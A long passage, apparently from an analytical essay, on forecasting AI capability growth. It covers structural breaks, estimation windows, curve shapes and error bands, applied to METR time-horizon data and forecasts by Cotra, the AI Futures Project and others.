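The global trend averages the old and new growth rates. After two years of faster growth, its slope has moved only a fifth of the way to the new rate, and the line ends 1.9 doublings below the latest observation. A five-year forecast from the line is about 10 doublings too low, 8 of those because its slope is too low. Adding autoregressive errors corrects the starting level, but the forecast then moves back towards the line.

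Holt's method adapts much faster, and its five-year forecast is only 1.5 doublings too low. But even if the growth rate never changed, noise in its estimate of that rate would typically put a five-year forecast off by 3.2 doublings, compared with 2.1 for the global trend.

The behavior of the random walk with drift depends on its estimation window. When estimated on all the data, it is about as slow to adjust to a new growth rate as the global trend. When estimated on the last eight quarters, it is slightly noisier than Holt's method.

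*Intercept Corrections and Structural Change* (Clements and Hendry, 1996) compares how two kinds of model forecast after a structural break. One kind pulls the forecast back towards a long-run relationship, and the other uses only the changes in a series. For a single series, the counterparts are a global trend with autoregressive errors and a random walk with drift. If the level shifts before the forecast date, the global trend model pulls the forecast back to a line that no longer applies, while the random walk with drift starts from the new level and has no bias.

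Forecasters can repair the first kind with an intercept correction, which adds the model's latest error to every later forecast. The correction also adds that period's noise, so it makes forecasts less precise if nothing has changed.

Clements and Hendry tested these ideas on UK wages, prices and unemployment. They estimated models on data up to 1979 and used them to forecast the 1980s, after a deep recession and a change in economic policy. Earlier work had found that models with long-run relationships tended to fail badly over this period, while a model of changes in the variables did reasonably well.

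Neither approach protects against a change in growth. If growth moves from g to g* after the forecaster has estimated it, both kinds of model have a bias that includes h·(g* − g), which increases with the lead time h. A forecaster could respond by assuming that the latest change will repeat every period, but that means estimating growth from a single observation. With quarterly surprises of 0.5 doublings, the error would typically reach 10 doublings over the 20 quarters of a five-year forecast.

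Another option is to fit the model directly at the forecast's lead time. Chevillon (2008) found that this can work better than chaining one-step forecasts when the data contain a break, unless the break comes near the end. This method can't be used for a five-year forecast of AI capabilities after a break in 2024, because no two observations since the break are five years apart.

### The trade-off between long and short windows

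After a break, a long window gives a biased estimate of growth and a short one gives a noisy estimate. Pesaran and Pick (2011), in *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows*, derived the size of both errors for a random walk with drift. Suppose growth rose by δ per period v periods ago, and the forecaster averages the last m changes, with m larger than v. A share (m − v)/m of those changes comes from before the break, so the estimate is too low by

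δ · (m − v)/m

Pesaran and Pick consider forecasts one period ahead. If growth doesn't change again, the same reasoning gives an expected squared error at lead time h of

σ²·h + h² · [δ²·((m − v)/m)² + σ²/m]

Without a break (δ = 0), this is Farmer and Lafond's formula before they allow for uncertainty about volatility. For the series in the earlier example, two years after growth doubled, the part of the error that comes from the growth rate is as follows at a lead time of five years:

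| Window | Bias | Typical error from noise | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0 doublings | 5.0 doublings | 5.0 doublings |
| 2 years | 0 doublings | 3.5 doublings | 3.5 doublings |
| 3 years | 3.3 doublings | 2.9 doublings | 4.4 doublings |
| 4 years | 5.0 doublings | 2.5 doublings | 5.6 doublings |
| 7 years | 7.1 doublings | 1.9 doublings | 7.4 doublings |

The two-year window is best here because it contains all the data since the break and nothing older. If growth had never changed, the seven-year window would be best, with a typical error of 1.9 doublings. The best window is the same at every lead time, since h² multiplies both the bias and the noise, but a poor choice of window adds more error at longer lead times.

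Old data can still help after a break. Adding k observations from before it to the v observations since then reduces the expected squared error if

δ² < σ² · (1/k + 1/v)

With a long record, 1/k is close to zero. Using the whole record then beats using only the data since the break if the growth rate changed by less than σ/√v, the standard error of the growth rate estimated from that newer data.

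*Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) reached similar conclusions for regression models. The best window includes more data from before the break when the break is small or recent, or when the series became noisier after it. The paper also stresses that forecasters seldom know the date or size of a break. In its simulations with a large break at observation 75 of 100, a standard dating procedure put the break at observation 62 on average.

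No single method was best throughout those simulations. When breaks were large, estimating the break date and using only later data worked well. When they were small, averaging forecasts from many windows, without dating the break, usually did better. When there was no break, using all the data was best, though the other methods' mean squared error was at most 2% or 3% higher.

### METR's three growth rates

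METR's January 2026 table shows how much the window matters for AI. The projections below run for two years from Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 and had a time horizon of 320 minutes.

| Data used | Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Projected time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.7 | 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 5.6 | 255 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 8.2 | 1,600 hours |

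At 40 hours a week, these are tasks of less than two weeks, about six weeks and 40 weeks. The choice of window alone makes a 23-fold difference, far more than the 4.3-fold width of METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5.

A random walk with drift is even more sensitive to where the window starts, because its estimated drift depends only on the first and last observations. METR estimates a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 version. Starting the window at the March version gives a doubling time of 151 days and a two-year projection of about 150 hours. Starting at the November version gives a doubling time of 116 days and a projection of about 420 hours.

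### Whether growth changed in 2024

When Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon in March 2025, they noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post in favor of the faster trend, the early estimate of the faster rate was a doubling every three to five months, based on only six data points.

Later data strengthened the case that growth has sped up, but partly because METR changed its tasks. The doubling time since 2024 was 108.9 days on the old suite and 88.6 days on the new one. For data since 2023, the confidence interval moved from 129–211 days to 107–161 days, so it no longer includes the long-run doubling time of 196 days. METR attributes the change to lower estimates for GPT-4 and higher ones for recent models, and thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The intervals cover uncertainty about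 which tasks the suite contains, but not about whether growth will continue. METR gives no interval for the estimate since 2024.

The starting date also raises the fast estimate. In METR's comparison of its software, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a time horizon of about 5 minutes on the new tasks. This was only half a doubling more than the first GPT-4, released 14 months earlier. The time horizon then doubled six times in the 18 months from GPT-4o to Opus 4.5. Data starting in 2024 therefore begin at the end of a slow period and include all of the fast one. If slow and fast periods alternate, the rate since 2024 is too high for a long-range forecast.

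The ECI provides a check that doesn't depend on METR's tasks. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and *METR Time Horizons* cites this finding in support of the acceleration in METR's own data. The agreement makes it less likely that a quirk of METR's task suite explains the acceleration. It is weaker evidence that the faster growth will last, because both measures cover many of the same models over the same period.

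Choosing a break date after seeing the data makes the evidence for a break look stronger than it is. Suppose growth is constant and a forecaster tests five possible break dates, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%. Tests on the same series overlap, so the true figure is lower but still well above 5%.

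Statisticians correct for this by requiring a larger difference. For a single change in a long series, the usual threshold of about 2 standard errors rises to about 3 when the forecaster searches most of the series for the date of the change. In the earlier comparison with other technologies, the gap between METR's growth rates was 2.6 or 4.3 standard deviations, depending on how volatility rises with growth. Only the larger figure passes the stricter threshold, and even that threshold is too low for a series this short.

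Persistent deviations from a trend can also look like breaks. Abdikhadir, who fits trends made of connected straight lines, warns that two common criteria for choosing the number of breaks tend to select too many when errors are autocorrelated. Unlike Abdikhadir's lines, METR's separate line for 2024 and 2025 doesn't have to meet the older trend, so it can more easily fit a temporary dip or peak.

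AI capability may instead have had a one-off rise in level in 2024 and 2025, when many developers greatly expanded their use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* argues that the 80% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times in five, stagnated after GPT-4, rose quickly as reinforcement learning expanded, and returned to its earlier slope after o3. If so, a forecaster should start from today's higher level but use the earlier, slower growth rate.

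The 80% time horizon is not reliable enough to settle the matter. In a March 2026 analysis, METR tried other reasonable curves for how success falls with task length. For recent models, these curves lowered the 50% time horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% time horizon by up to 100%. Some of the difference between the two trends may therefore come from METR's choice of curve.

There is fairly good evidence that growth since 2023 has been faster than the trend since 2019. The evidence that a doubling time of 89 days is the new long-run rate is much weaker. The post itself forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once spending on reinforcement learning makes up a large share of compute spending and can't keep growing faster than the rest.

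The two-year projection depends heavily on when such a slowdown happens. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 88.6 days for one more year after Opus 4.5 and then goes back to doubling every 196.5 days, the projection is about 340 hours. That is nearly five times the projection with an immediate return to the old rate, and about a fifth of the projection without a slowdown.

### Checking the windows against later models

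A fair check needs values from the same tasks and the same statistical method. METR's correction of March 2026 cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, which puts Opus 4.5 somewhere between 256 and 320 minutes. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later with a corrected estimate of 12.0 hours. The three growth rates would have predicted the following:

| Data used | Forecast from 320 minutes | Forecast from 256 minutes |
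|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 6.9 hours | 5.5 hours |
| Since 2023 | 7.9 hours | 6.3 hours |
| Since 2024 | 9.4 hours | 7.6 hours |

The forecast from the shortest window came closest, but all three were too low. All three also fall within the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR excluded the publicly available tasks, its estimate for Opus 4.6 dropped by 40%, to 7.2 hours, mostly because the model had done very well on five public tasks in machine-learning research. Against this lower estimate, the shortest window is no longer clearly the most accurate.

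The check is also too short to tell which window forecasts better. Their forecasts differ by a factor of less than 1.4 after two and a half months, compared with a factor of 23 after two years.

Later models help less than you might expect. Poleg's chart of METR's results file, which covers 26 models up to April 2026, gives doubling times of about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023. In January, they were 196.5 and 130.8 days. Growth since 2023 has therefore continued at about the same rate, and the whole-series estimate is slowly moving toward that rate. The newer figures include the March correction, which lowers recent values and so pushes the comparison with January toward slower growth.

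Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the time horizon would pass METR's 16-hour limit for reliable values in about 12 weeks at the slowest of the three rates and about 5 weeks at the fastest. The suite therefore could no longer distinguish the windows soon after their forecasts began to diverge. Adding longer tasks would raise the limit, but a growth rate measured across old and new tasks could change just because the tasks did. To compare models on the same tasks, forecasters would also need older models' results on the new ones.

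### Ajeya Cotra's forecast and revision

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, faced the window problem when she predicted, on 14 January 2026, the longest time horizon any model would have at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. She explained on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied slightly less than 20 hours, and that she raised this a little because growth might have sped up.

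METR's new table came out two weeks later. On the older suite, Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 289 minutes. Trends fitted to data starting in 2019, 2023 and 2024 imply time horizons of 20, 26 and 62 hours by the end of 2026. Her median forecast was between the first two, and her 80th percentile was well below the third. She had therefore given a lasting change in the growth rate less than a 20% chance.

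After the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative, and that she now expected a time horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. With steady growth toward her original December forecast of 24 hours, the best model in February would have had a time horizon of roughly 6.5 to 7 hours. The measured 12 hours was less than one doubling above that, but she raised her December forecast by more than two doublings. She revised both the level and the growth rate, as Holt's method does. Getting from 12 hours in February to 100 in December takes a doubling time of about 108 days, which is much closer to METR's rate since 2024 than to the long-run rate she had started with.

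The measurement alone would not justify such a large revision, since its confidence interval includes 7 hours. Cotra said she didn't take the number literally, and she had other evidence. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once, and AI agents had built a browser and a compiler from very precise specifications, work that would take people weeks or months. Checking a surprising measurement against other evidence is a sensible way to judge whether it is noise, though results on precisely specified projects may not carry over to METR's less precise tasks.

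Cotra also doubts that hours of work measure difficulty equally well at every length. A team can often split a month-long project into smaller pieces, so an AI that handles 80-hour tasks might manage much longer projects by dividing them up. Time horizons could then grow faster without any change in the pace of technical progress, and forecasts based on growth rates from short tasks would be too low.

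### Averaging windows and weighting recent data

A forecaster who can't tell when a break occurred can average the forecasts from several windows. Pesaran and Pick calculated how well this works for a series of 100 observations. The table shows the squared error in the estimated growth rate, as a multiple of σ², with and without a break of one standard deviation 20 periods before the forecast.

| Data used | No break | Break 20 periods ago |
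|---|---|---|
| All 100 observations | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| Last 20 observations | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Last 5 observations | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average of all windows from 5 to 100 observations | 0.02 | 0.27 |

Averaging adds very little error if growth was constant and removes more than half of the error if it wasn't. The 20-observation window is more accurate after the break, but only a forecaster who knew the break date would know to choose it. When Pesaran and Pick estimated the date from the data, averaging was more accurate than using the estimated date for breaks smaller than one standard deviation, but less accurate for breaks of one standard deviation.

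Their test on real data is less informative. For weekly returns on 20 stock-index futures, the typical error from averaging was 3% smaller than from dating breaks and using only later data, and almost the same as from using all the data. Weekly returns are so close to unpredictable that no method could have done much better.

For METR's series, averaging the three projections on the log scale gives 5.8 doublings in two years, which puts the time horizon at about 307 hours. Weighting the windows equally still favours recent data, because models from 2024 and 2025 affect all three growth rates, those from 2023 affect two, and older ones affect only one. Averaging also lets forecasters avoid deciding whether the growth rate changed in 2024, which is its main advantage over picking one window.

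Weighting observations by recency, as exponential smoothing does, has a similar effect. Each change gets a fraction w of the weight of the one after it. In a long series, the resulting growth rate is as noisy as a plain average over

(1 + w)/(1 − w)

observations. With w = 0.8 per quarter, that is 9 quarters, and with w = 0.9 it is 19. Pesaran and Pick found that the results depended heavily on this fraction. With w = 0.95, recency weighting beat averaging across windows after large breaks but lost after small ones, and with w = 0.99 it was the other way round. Recency weighting therefore replaces the choice of a window with the choice of w, which is no easier, while averaging across windows mainly requires a minimum length. Pesaran and Timmermann suggest at least two or three observations for each number the model has to estimate.

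### Allowing for future breaks

All these methods deal with breaks that have already happened. *Forecasting with Breaks* (Clements and Hendry, 2006) treats breaks after the forecast date as a separate problem. The forecaster can't anticipate them by choosing a different window, but can widen the error band.

Suppose that at the start of each year after the first, there is a probability p that yearly growth changes, with increases and decreases equally likely and a typical size of s. A change with j years left moves the final level by j times its size, so future breaks add the following to the forecast variance at a lead time of h years:

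p · s² · (1² + 2² + … + (h − 1)²)

The next table uses p = 0.2 and s = 1.5 doublings a year. The other errors come from a random walk with a volatility of one doubling a year. The forecaster estimates the walk's drift from seven yearly changes.

| Lead time | Typical error without future breaks | Typical error with future breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.1 doublings | 1.1 doublings |
| 2 years | 1.6 doublings | 1.7 doublings |
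| 5 years | 2.9 doublings | 4.7 doublings |
| 10 years | 4.9 doublings | 12.4 doublings |

Future breaks add little error to a two-year forecast but cause most of the error in a ten-year one. Both p and s are guesses, because a seven-year series with at most one or two breaks has too little data to estimate them reliably. The calculation also assumes that growth is as likely to speed up as to slow down. A forecaster who expects compute growth to slow should change that assumption.

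*Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions* (Müller and Watson, 2016) develops a more formal method for series whose persistence is unknown. Müller and Watson forecast the average growth rate over a long period. Multiplying that rate by the length of the period and adding today's level gives the future level. Their examples include US income per person and inflation, with quarterly data from 1947 to 2014.

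Müller and Watson first reduce the data to its average and 12 slow waves, because quarterly fluctuations contain little reliable information about growth over decades. They then consider a family of models in which growth may vary around a fixed average, return to it slowly or wander without limit. The data can't show which model is right, so they give each one a prior weight and calculate an interval that averages over them. This interval can be too narrow under some of the models, so they widen it until it contains the outcome with at least the stated probability whichever model is true.

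Time horizons are a harder case than theirs. In one of their examples, the forecast covers a period about half as long as the data, whereas a five-year forecast of time horizons covers one about 70% as long. Their formulas also rely on large samples, and METR's frontier series has barely as many models as they have waves. But a forecaster can still follow their principle of choosing a band that is wide enough under several assumptions about how growth behaves.

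For METR's series, the average of the three growth rates implies 14.6 doublings in five years. If errors are normally distributed with the typical size from the table, 4.7 doublings, an 80% band runs from about 9 to 21 doublings. METR's slowest and fastest growth rates give the same range, so on these assumptions the outcome would fall outside their forecasts one time in five.

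## Exponential, faster than exponential or levelling off

A structural break changes the growth rate once. A forecaster can instead fit a curve whose growth rate rises or falls a little every month, and keeps doing so throughout the forecast. For time horizons, the main alternatives to exponential growth are two curves that bend upwards on a log scale and one that levels off.

### Four curves and their long-run behaviour

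Let y be the time horizon and t the number of years from today. Under exponential growth, log₂ y follows a straight line, log₂ y = L + g·t, with a constant g doublings a year. The time horizon eventually passes any threshold but is finite at every date.

A quadratic in logs adds a term for curvature:

log₂ y = L + g·t + c·t²

The growth rate is now g + 2c·t. If c is positive, the growth rate rises without limit, though the time horizon is finite at every date. If c is negative, the curve eventually peaks and falls, which is impossible for a frontier series.

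A hyperbola becomes infinite at a finite date T:

y = A / (T − t)^q

The time horizon doubles each time the time remaining until T shrinks by a factor of 2^(1/q). Each doubling therefore takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before, and infinitely many doublings occur before T.

A logistic curve levels off at a ceiling K:

y = K / (1 + e^(−r·(t − t₀)))

Long before the date t₀, the curve grows almost exactly exponentially at rate r. Its relative growth rate, r·(1 − y/K), falls as y approaches the ceiling K. At t₀, the inflection point, y is half of K and is rising fastest in hours per year.

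The next table compares four such curves. In all of them, the time horizon was 56 seconds four years ago and is 4 hours today. The quadratic has c = 0.1, the hyperbola becomes infinite in eight years, and the logistic has a ceiling of 16 hours.

| Date | Exponential | Quadratic in logs | Hyperbola | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years ago | 56 seconds | 56 seconds | 56 seconds | 56 seconds |
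| 2 years ago | 15 minutes | 11 minutes | 11 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Today | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| In 1 year | 16 hours | 23 hours | 25 hours | 9 hours |
| In 2 years | 64 hours | 147 hours | 204 hours | 14 hours |
| In 5 years | 4,096 hours | 93,000 hours | 2.7 million hours | 16 hours |

Two years ago, the highest curve was only 1.5 times as high as the lowest. METR's confidence interval for a single model can span a factor of more than four, so results from a dozen models aren't enough to tell these curves apart reliably. Five years from now, the highest will be more than 160,000 times as high as the lowest.

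A ceiling is particularly hard to detect in advance. A logistic curve that has reached a tenth of its ceiling is only 10% below the exponential it started as. At a quarter of its ceiling, it is 25% (0.4 doublings) below that exponential, with only two doublings of growth left.

### Comparisons on METR's data

Kwa and colleagues fitted three curves to data from their 12 frontier models. The exponential had an R² of at least 0.96, while linear growth and a hyperbola fitted poorly. They did not fit curves with more parameters, because with only 12 models these would probably overfit. They also argued that without any sign of levelling off, it is essentially impossible to predict whether or when growth will plateau. *Think Fast*, a June 2026 paper, also favours the exponential, with an R² of 0.87 compared with 0.82 for a hyperbola and 0.46 for linear growth. Its hyperbolic fit was unstable.

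These results rule out linear growth but are weaker evidence against faster-than-exponential growth. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, compares the exponential and the hyperbola by Akaike weights, which measure each curve's relative support after a penalty for extra parameters. For METR's 50% time horizon, the weights were 0.55 for the exponential and 0.45 for the hyperbola, close to a tie. The comparison leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3, and according to the post, the weights depend heavily on which AI models are included.

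Another forum post, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, tests the shapes with a Bayesian model from educational testing, treating AIs as students and tasks as exam questions. The model estimates each AI's ability and each task's difficulty, and lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Ability follows one of four curves over time: a straight line (which means exponential growth in time horizons), a quadratic, a power law that can bend either way, or a curve with a ceiling.

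All four fitted about equally well. Their scores for predicting observations left out of the fit differed by at most about 6 points, and their predicted probabilities of success were almost equally well calibrated. The forecasts were much less alike. These are the mean dates at which the time horizon reaches one month and 125 years of human work, with 95% intervals:

| Curve for ability | One month | 125 years |
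|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |

The curve with a ceiling almost never reached the one-month or 125-year task thresholds. The dates from the straight line and the quadratic differ by 10 months for one-month tasks and by 31 months for 125-year tasks. The gap grows because the doublings between the two thresholds, about 10.6 in all, take 4.4 months each on the straight line and 2.4 months each on the quadratic. The data contain no doublings in that range.

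The curved models also give less precise dates. For the 125-year threshold, the interval is 28 months wide for the straight line, 44 for the quadratic and 49 for the power law. All three intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats the human completion times as exact.

The fitted power law suggests faster-than-exponential growth, but a smooth curve can show continuing acceleration where there was only a single speed-up. A METR researcher commented that the analysis covered only recent models and that some of the curves would probably fit the years since 2019 badly. The post's author then refitted all four curves to the full data. They still fitted about equally well, but the data had a visible kink that no smooth curve followed closely.

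The author also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. Fitting it barely changed the date assumed beforehand, so the data contained almost no information about that date.

### A logistic fit with an inflection in 2025

The best-known argument for levelling off comes from Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 frontier models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, so on this curve growth had already begun to slow.

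The result depends on the measure of error. Kwa and colleagues fitted their line to the logarithms of the time horizons, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors. Ge and colleagues minimized the squared error in the time horizons themselves, which gives the largest values most of the influence. Predicting 1 minute for GPT-2 instead of 2 seconds is wrong by a factor of 30, but it adds only 0.9 to the sum of squared errors in minutes. Missing GPT-5's 137 minutes by 10% adds 188, about 200 times as much. The fit therefore follows the 2025 models closely and is weak evidence about the earlier trend. The time horizons of a few models from a single year can easily fall near a straight line when plotted in minutes, and a logistic curve is nearly straight around its inflection.

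The logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, so they typically missed by about 5 and 18 minutes respectively. But METR did not choose its exponential to minimize this error, and the logistic has an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

They also propose a model in which two technologies multiply each other:

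y = γ₁ · B(t) · (1 + γ₂ · R(t))

B is the capability of the base model, before any training in reasoning. R is the quality of its reasoning, which counts as zero for models that don't reason before answering. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part contributes. When both B and R are logistic curves, the estimated inflection points are in November 2024 for the base model and June 2026 for reasoning.

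Ge and colleagues explain why such a product can look exponential by proving a result about several logistic curves with the same growth rate and evenly spaced inflections. Before the first inflection, the product grows at the sum of the curves' growth rates. Each inflection then removes one rate from the sum, until the product levels off. With two curves, growth falls from twice the individual rate to the individual rate, then to zero. Exponential growth can last only if new technologies keep arriving. They leave others to judge whether another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning is likely.

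Growth in this simplified product can only slow down, so it can't account for the faster growth in time horizons after 2024. The fitted model can, because reasoning enters the model late and has its own growth rate.

The errors of the fitted versions are hard to interpret. With exponential curves for B and R, the model had a mean squared error of 2,875, far higher than that of METR's plain exponential. Yet the model includes the plain exponential as a special case (γ₂ = 0), so it could have fitted at least as well. It did worse because Ge and colleagues fitted it to success and failure on individual tasks rather than minimizing the error they report. Its high error is therefore weak evidence against exponential growth.

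They say they aim to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible. A later version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a firmer title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but the argument in its abstract still depends on the inflection point having passed.

### Checking the ceiling against later models

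A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection, so this fit implies a ceiling that can be checked against later models. In METR's data, o3 had a time horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 had one of 137 minutes in August. The fit typically misses by 5 minutes, so it must have been at about 2 hours at its inflection in June, which puts its ceiling at about 4 hours.

| Model | Time horizon | Task suite |
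|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | Old |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | New |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | New |

Opus 4.5 came out in the same month as the last model in the fit, and METR measured it on the same task suite. METR's estimate for it is already above the ceiling, but the confidence interval runs from 1.8 to 20.4 hours, so the excess could be due to chance.

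The result for Opus 4.6 is harder to dismiss. Even the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling, and so is the 7.2 hours that METR obtained without the public tasks. The effect of changing the task suite is too small to explain the gap, since the new suite gave Opus 4.5 between 4.3 and 5.3 hours, close to the old value. METR evaluated another Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, in March 2026 and found a time horizon at least four times the ceiling, though METR can't measure time horizons reliably in that range.

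The plain logistic fit therefore failed within months. The model with separate base and reasoning capability is harder to test, because it stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and only then levels off. It was probably still too low by early 2026. Kwa and colleagues' doubling time of 207 days and central date of mid-2029 for one-month tasks imply a time horizon of about 4 hours in mid-2026, but Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours by February. The long-run exponential was also too low, but a faster growth rate can correct that, whereas a predicted ceiling is wrong once the series passes it.

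None of this rules out growth levelling off. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts that every exponential must eventually flatten but argues that this is a weak reply to a forecast about AI. The existence of a limit doesn't imply that it is just above today's level. In an epidemic, forecasters know roughly where the limit is because the size of the population limits the number of cases, but nobody knows of a comparable number for time horizons.

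### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects time horizons to grow faster than exponentially. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) argues that if AI eventually outperforms humans on tasks of every length, its time horizon will be infinite. To reach infinity, the trend must at some point become steeper than an exponential, which is finite at every date. It would be odd if an AI that reliably finished ten-year projects needed years of further progress to manage twenty-year ones.

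This argument is separate from the idea that AI will speed up AI research, which the group models as another source of acceleration. The group also allows for slower growth in compute and other inputs, which would bend the trend downwards.

Kwa and colleagues accept that if someone builds an AI that succeeds at least half the time on every task human experts can do, growth over the whole period must have been faster than exponential. Such an AI has an infinite 50% time horizon by definition.

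In a comment to the AI Futures Project, a reader objected that any AI is a finite system, so its time horizon might grow from 10 years to 1,000 or 10,000 but would always be finite. The reply was that although exponentials are far more common in general, METR's measure is an exception.

The disagreement is partly about how success depends on task length. As long as β, the steepness in METR's formula, is above zero, a long enough task will push success below 50%, so the time horizon is finite. The horizon becomes infinite only if task length stops affecting success. In METR's data, people's success rate also fell as tasks got longer.

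*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* avoids this problem by comparing AIs with people instead of with a fixed 50%. It fits a curve to the success rates of METR's human testers and finds the task length at which the human and AI curves cross. If a is the height of the AI's curve and b is how steeply it falls with the logarithm of task length, the crossing point is

log t = (a − a_human) / (b − b_human)

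AIs do better than the testers on short tasks, but their success rate falls more steeply as tasks get longer. The crossing point is the task length at which the two success rates are equal. If the AI's slope becomes as shallow as the human one, the crossing point becomes infinite. The AI is then more reliable than the testers at every length, even though its own success rate still falls on longer tasks.

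By the human-relative measure, GPT-5 was more reliable than the testers on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours, while its 50% time horizon was 2.3 hours. The human-relative measure doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% time horizon. The hyperbola had an Akaike weight of 0.99.

The same formula makes the measure extremely unstable. The human slope was 0.38. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, had a slope of 0.58, which gave a crossing point of 440 minutes. Opus 4.5 had a slope of 0.40, which gave a crossing point of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years.

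The human data are also weak. METR doubts that its testers had enough incentive to finish long tasks, and the fitted curve puts their success rate on 16-hour tasks at about 22%. If better-motivated people would succeed on 50% of these tasks, the crossing point for Opus 4.5 falls to 36 minutes, slightly below that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The post warns against taking the 444 billion figure literally and calls for better human data.

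The argument gives a good reason to expect a hyperbola for a human-relative measure, but not for METR's 50% time horizon. For that measure, the same post finds that neither a hyperbola nor an exponential fits clearly better.

In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures forecasters, leaned against treating the speed-up since 2024 as evidence of faster-than-exponential growth. Other benchmarks had sped up too, including ones with no theoretical reason to grow that way. He thought the expansion of reinforcement learning was a more likely cause, and so expected growth to slow again.

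The group's earlier forecasts were also somewhat too fast. By December 2025, the 80% time horizon had grown more slowly than the median settings of the group's April 2025 model implied, which delayed its forecast for automated coding by 0.6 years. That revision did not include Opus 4.5's strong result on the 50% time horizon.

### How much depends on one parameter

A single number can describe how strongly a hyperbola bends: the time each doubling takes as a fraction r of the one before. If the next doubling takes D months, then n doublings take

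D · (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

With r below 1, even infinitely many doublings take only D/(1 − r) months. Going from a time horizon of 4 hours to one of 125 years takes about 16 doublings. If the next one takes six months, the results are:

| Time per doubling | 16 doublings take | Time horizon becomes infinite after |
|---|---|---|
| 5% longer each time | 11.8 years | Never |
| Constant | 8.0 years | Never |
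| 5% shorter each time | 5.6 years | 10 years |
| 10% shorter each time | 4.1 years | 5 years |
| 20% shorter each time | 2.4 years | 2.5 years |

The hyperbola in this section's first table also has doublings that get 5% shorter each time, and it stayed within about half a doubling of the exponential over the four years of data. That difference is barely detectable in METR's data, but it moves the 16-doubling date by more than two years.

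The AI Futures model has a similar parameter, the doubling difficulty growth factor, which applies to the inputs to AI progress instead of calendar time. METR accepts the argument for eventual faster-than-exponential growth as a good one but objects that there is little data on this parameter. Changing the parameter can move the model's date for the first automated coder, an AI that could replace a leading AI project's entire coding staff, from 2028 to 2050.

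METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) proposes a model with 8 parameters instead of 33, arguing that complex models are more prone to overfitting and more sensitive to their assumptions. Its forecast ranges from 2028 to 2049.

Kokotajlo's forecast is also sensitive to the shape of the trend. Switching to a purely exponential trend, with his other settings unchanged, moved the automated coder from 2029 to 2034. An exponential that doubled about every four months, as time horizons had recently done, gave 2030, only a year later than his faster-than-exponential trend. He also noted that changing the shape of the trend might require changing the time horizon an automated coder needs, because the shape affects what very long time horizons mean.

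### When curvature is worth estimating

Estimating curvature involves the same kind of trade-off as choosing an estimation window. Suppose the yearly growth of a series itself rises by k doublings a year, every year. A random walk with drift that uses the last m yearly changes ignores this, so its forecast at a lead time of h years is too low by

k · h · (h + m) / 2

The forecaster can instead estimate k by fitting a line to the yearly changes. If their volatility is σ, the estimate has a standard error of

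σ · √(12 / (m·(m² − 1)))

An error in k is multiplied by the same h·(h + m)/2. Estimating curvature therefore improves the forecast only if the true k is larger than its standard error, whatever the lead time. With seven yearly changes and a volatility of one doubling, the standard error is 0.19. If growth is in fact constant, estimating k adds the following error:

| Lead time | Typical error, constant growth assumed | Typical error, curvature estimated |
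|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.1 doublings | 1.3 doublings |
| 2 years | 1.6 doublings | 2.3 doublings |
| 5 years | 2.9 doublings | 6.4 doublings |
| 10 years | 4.9 doublings | 16.8 doublings |

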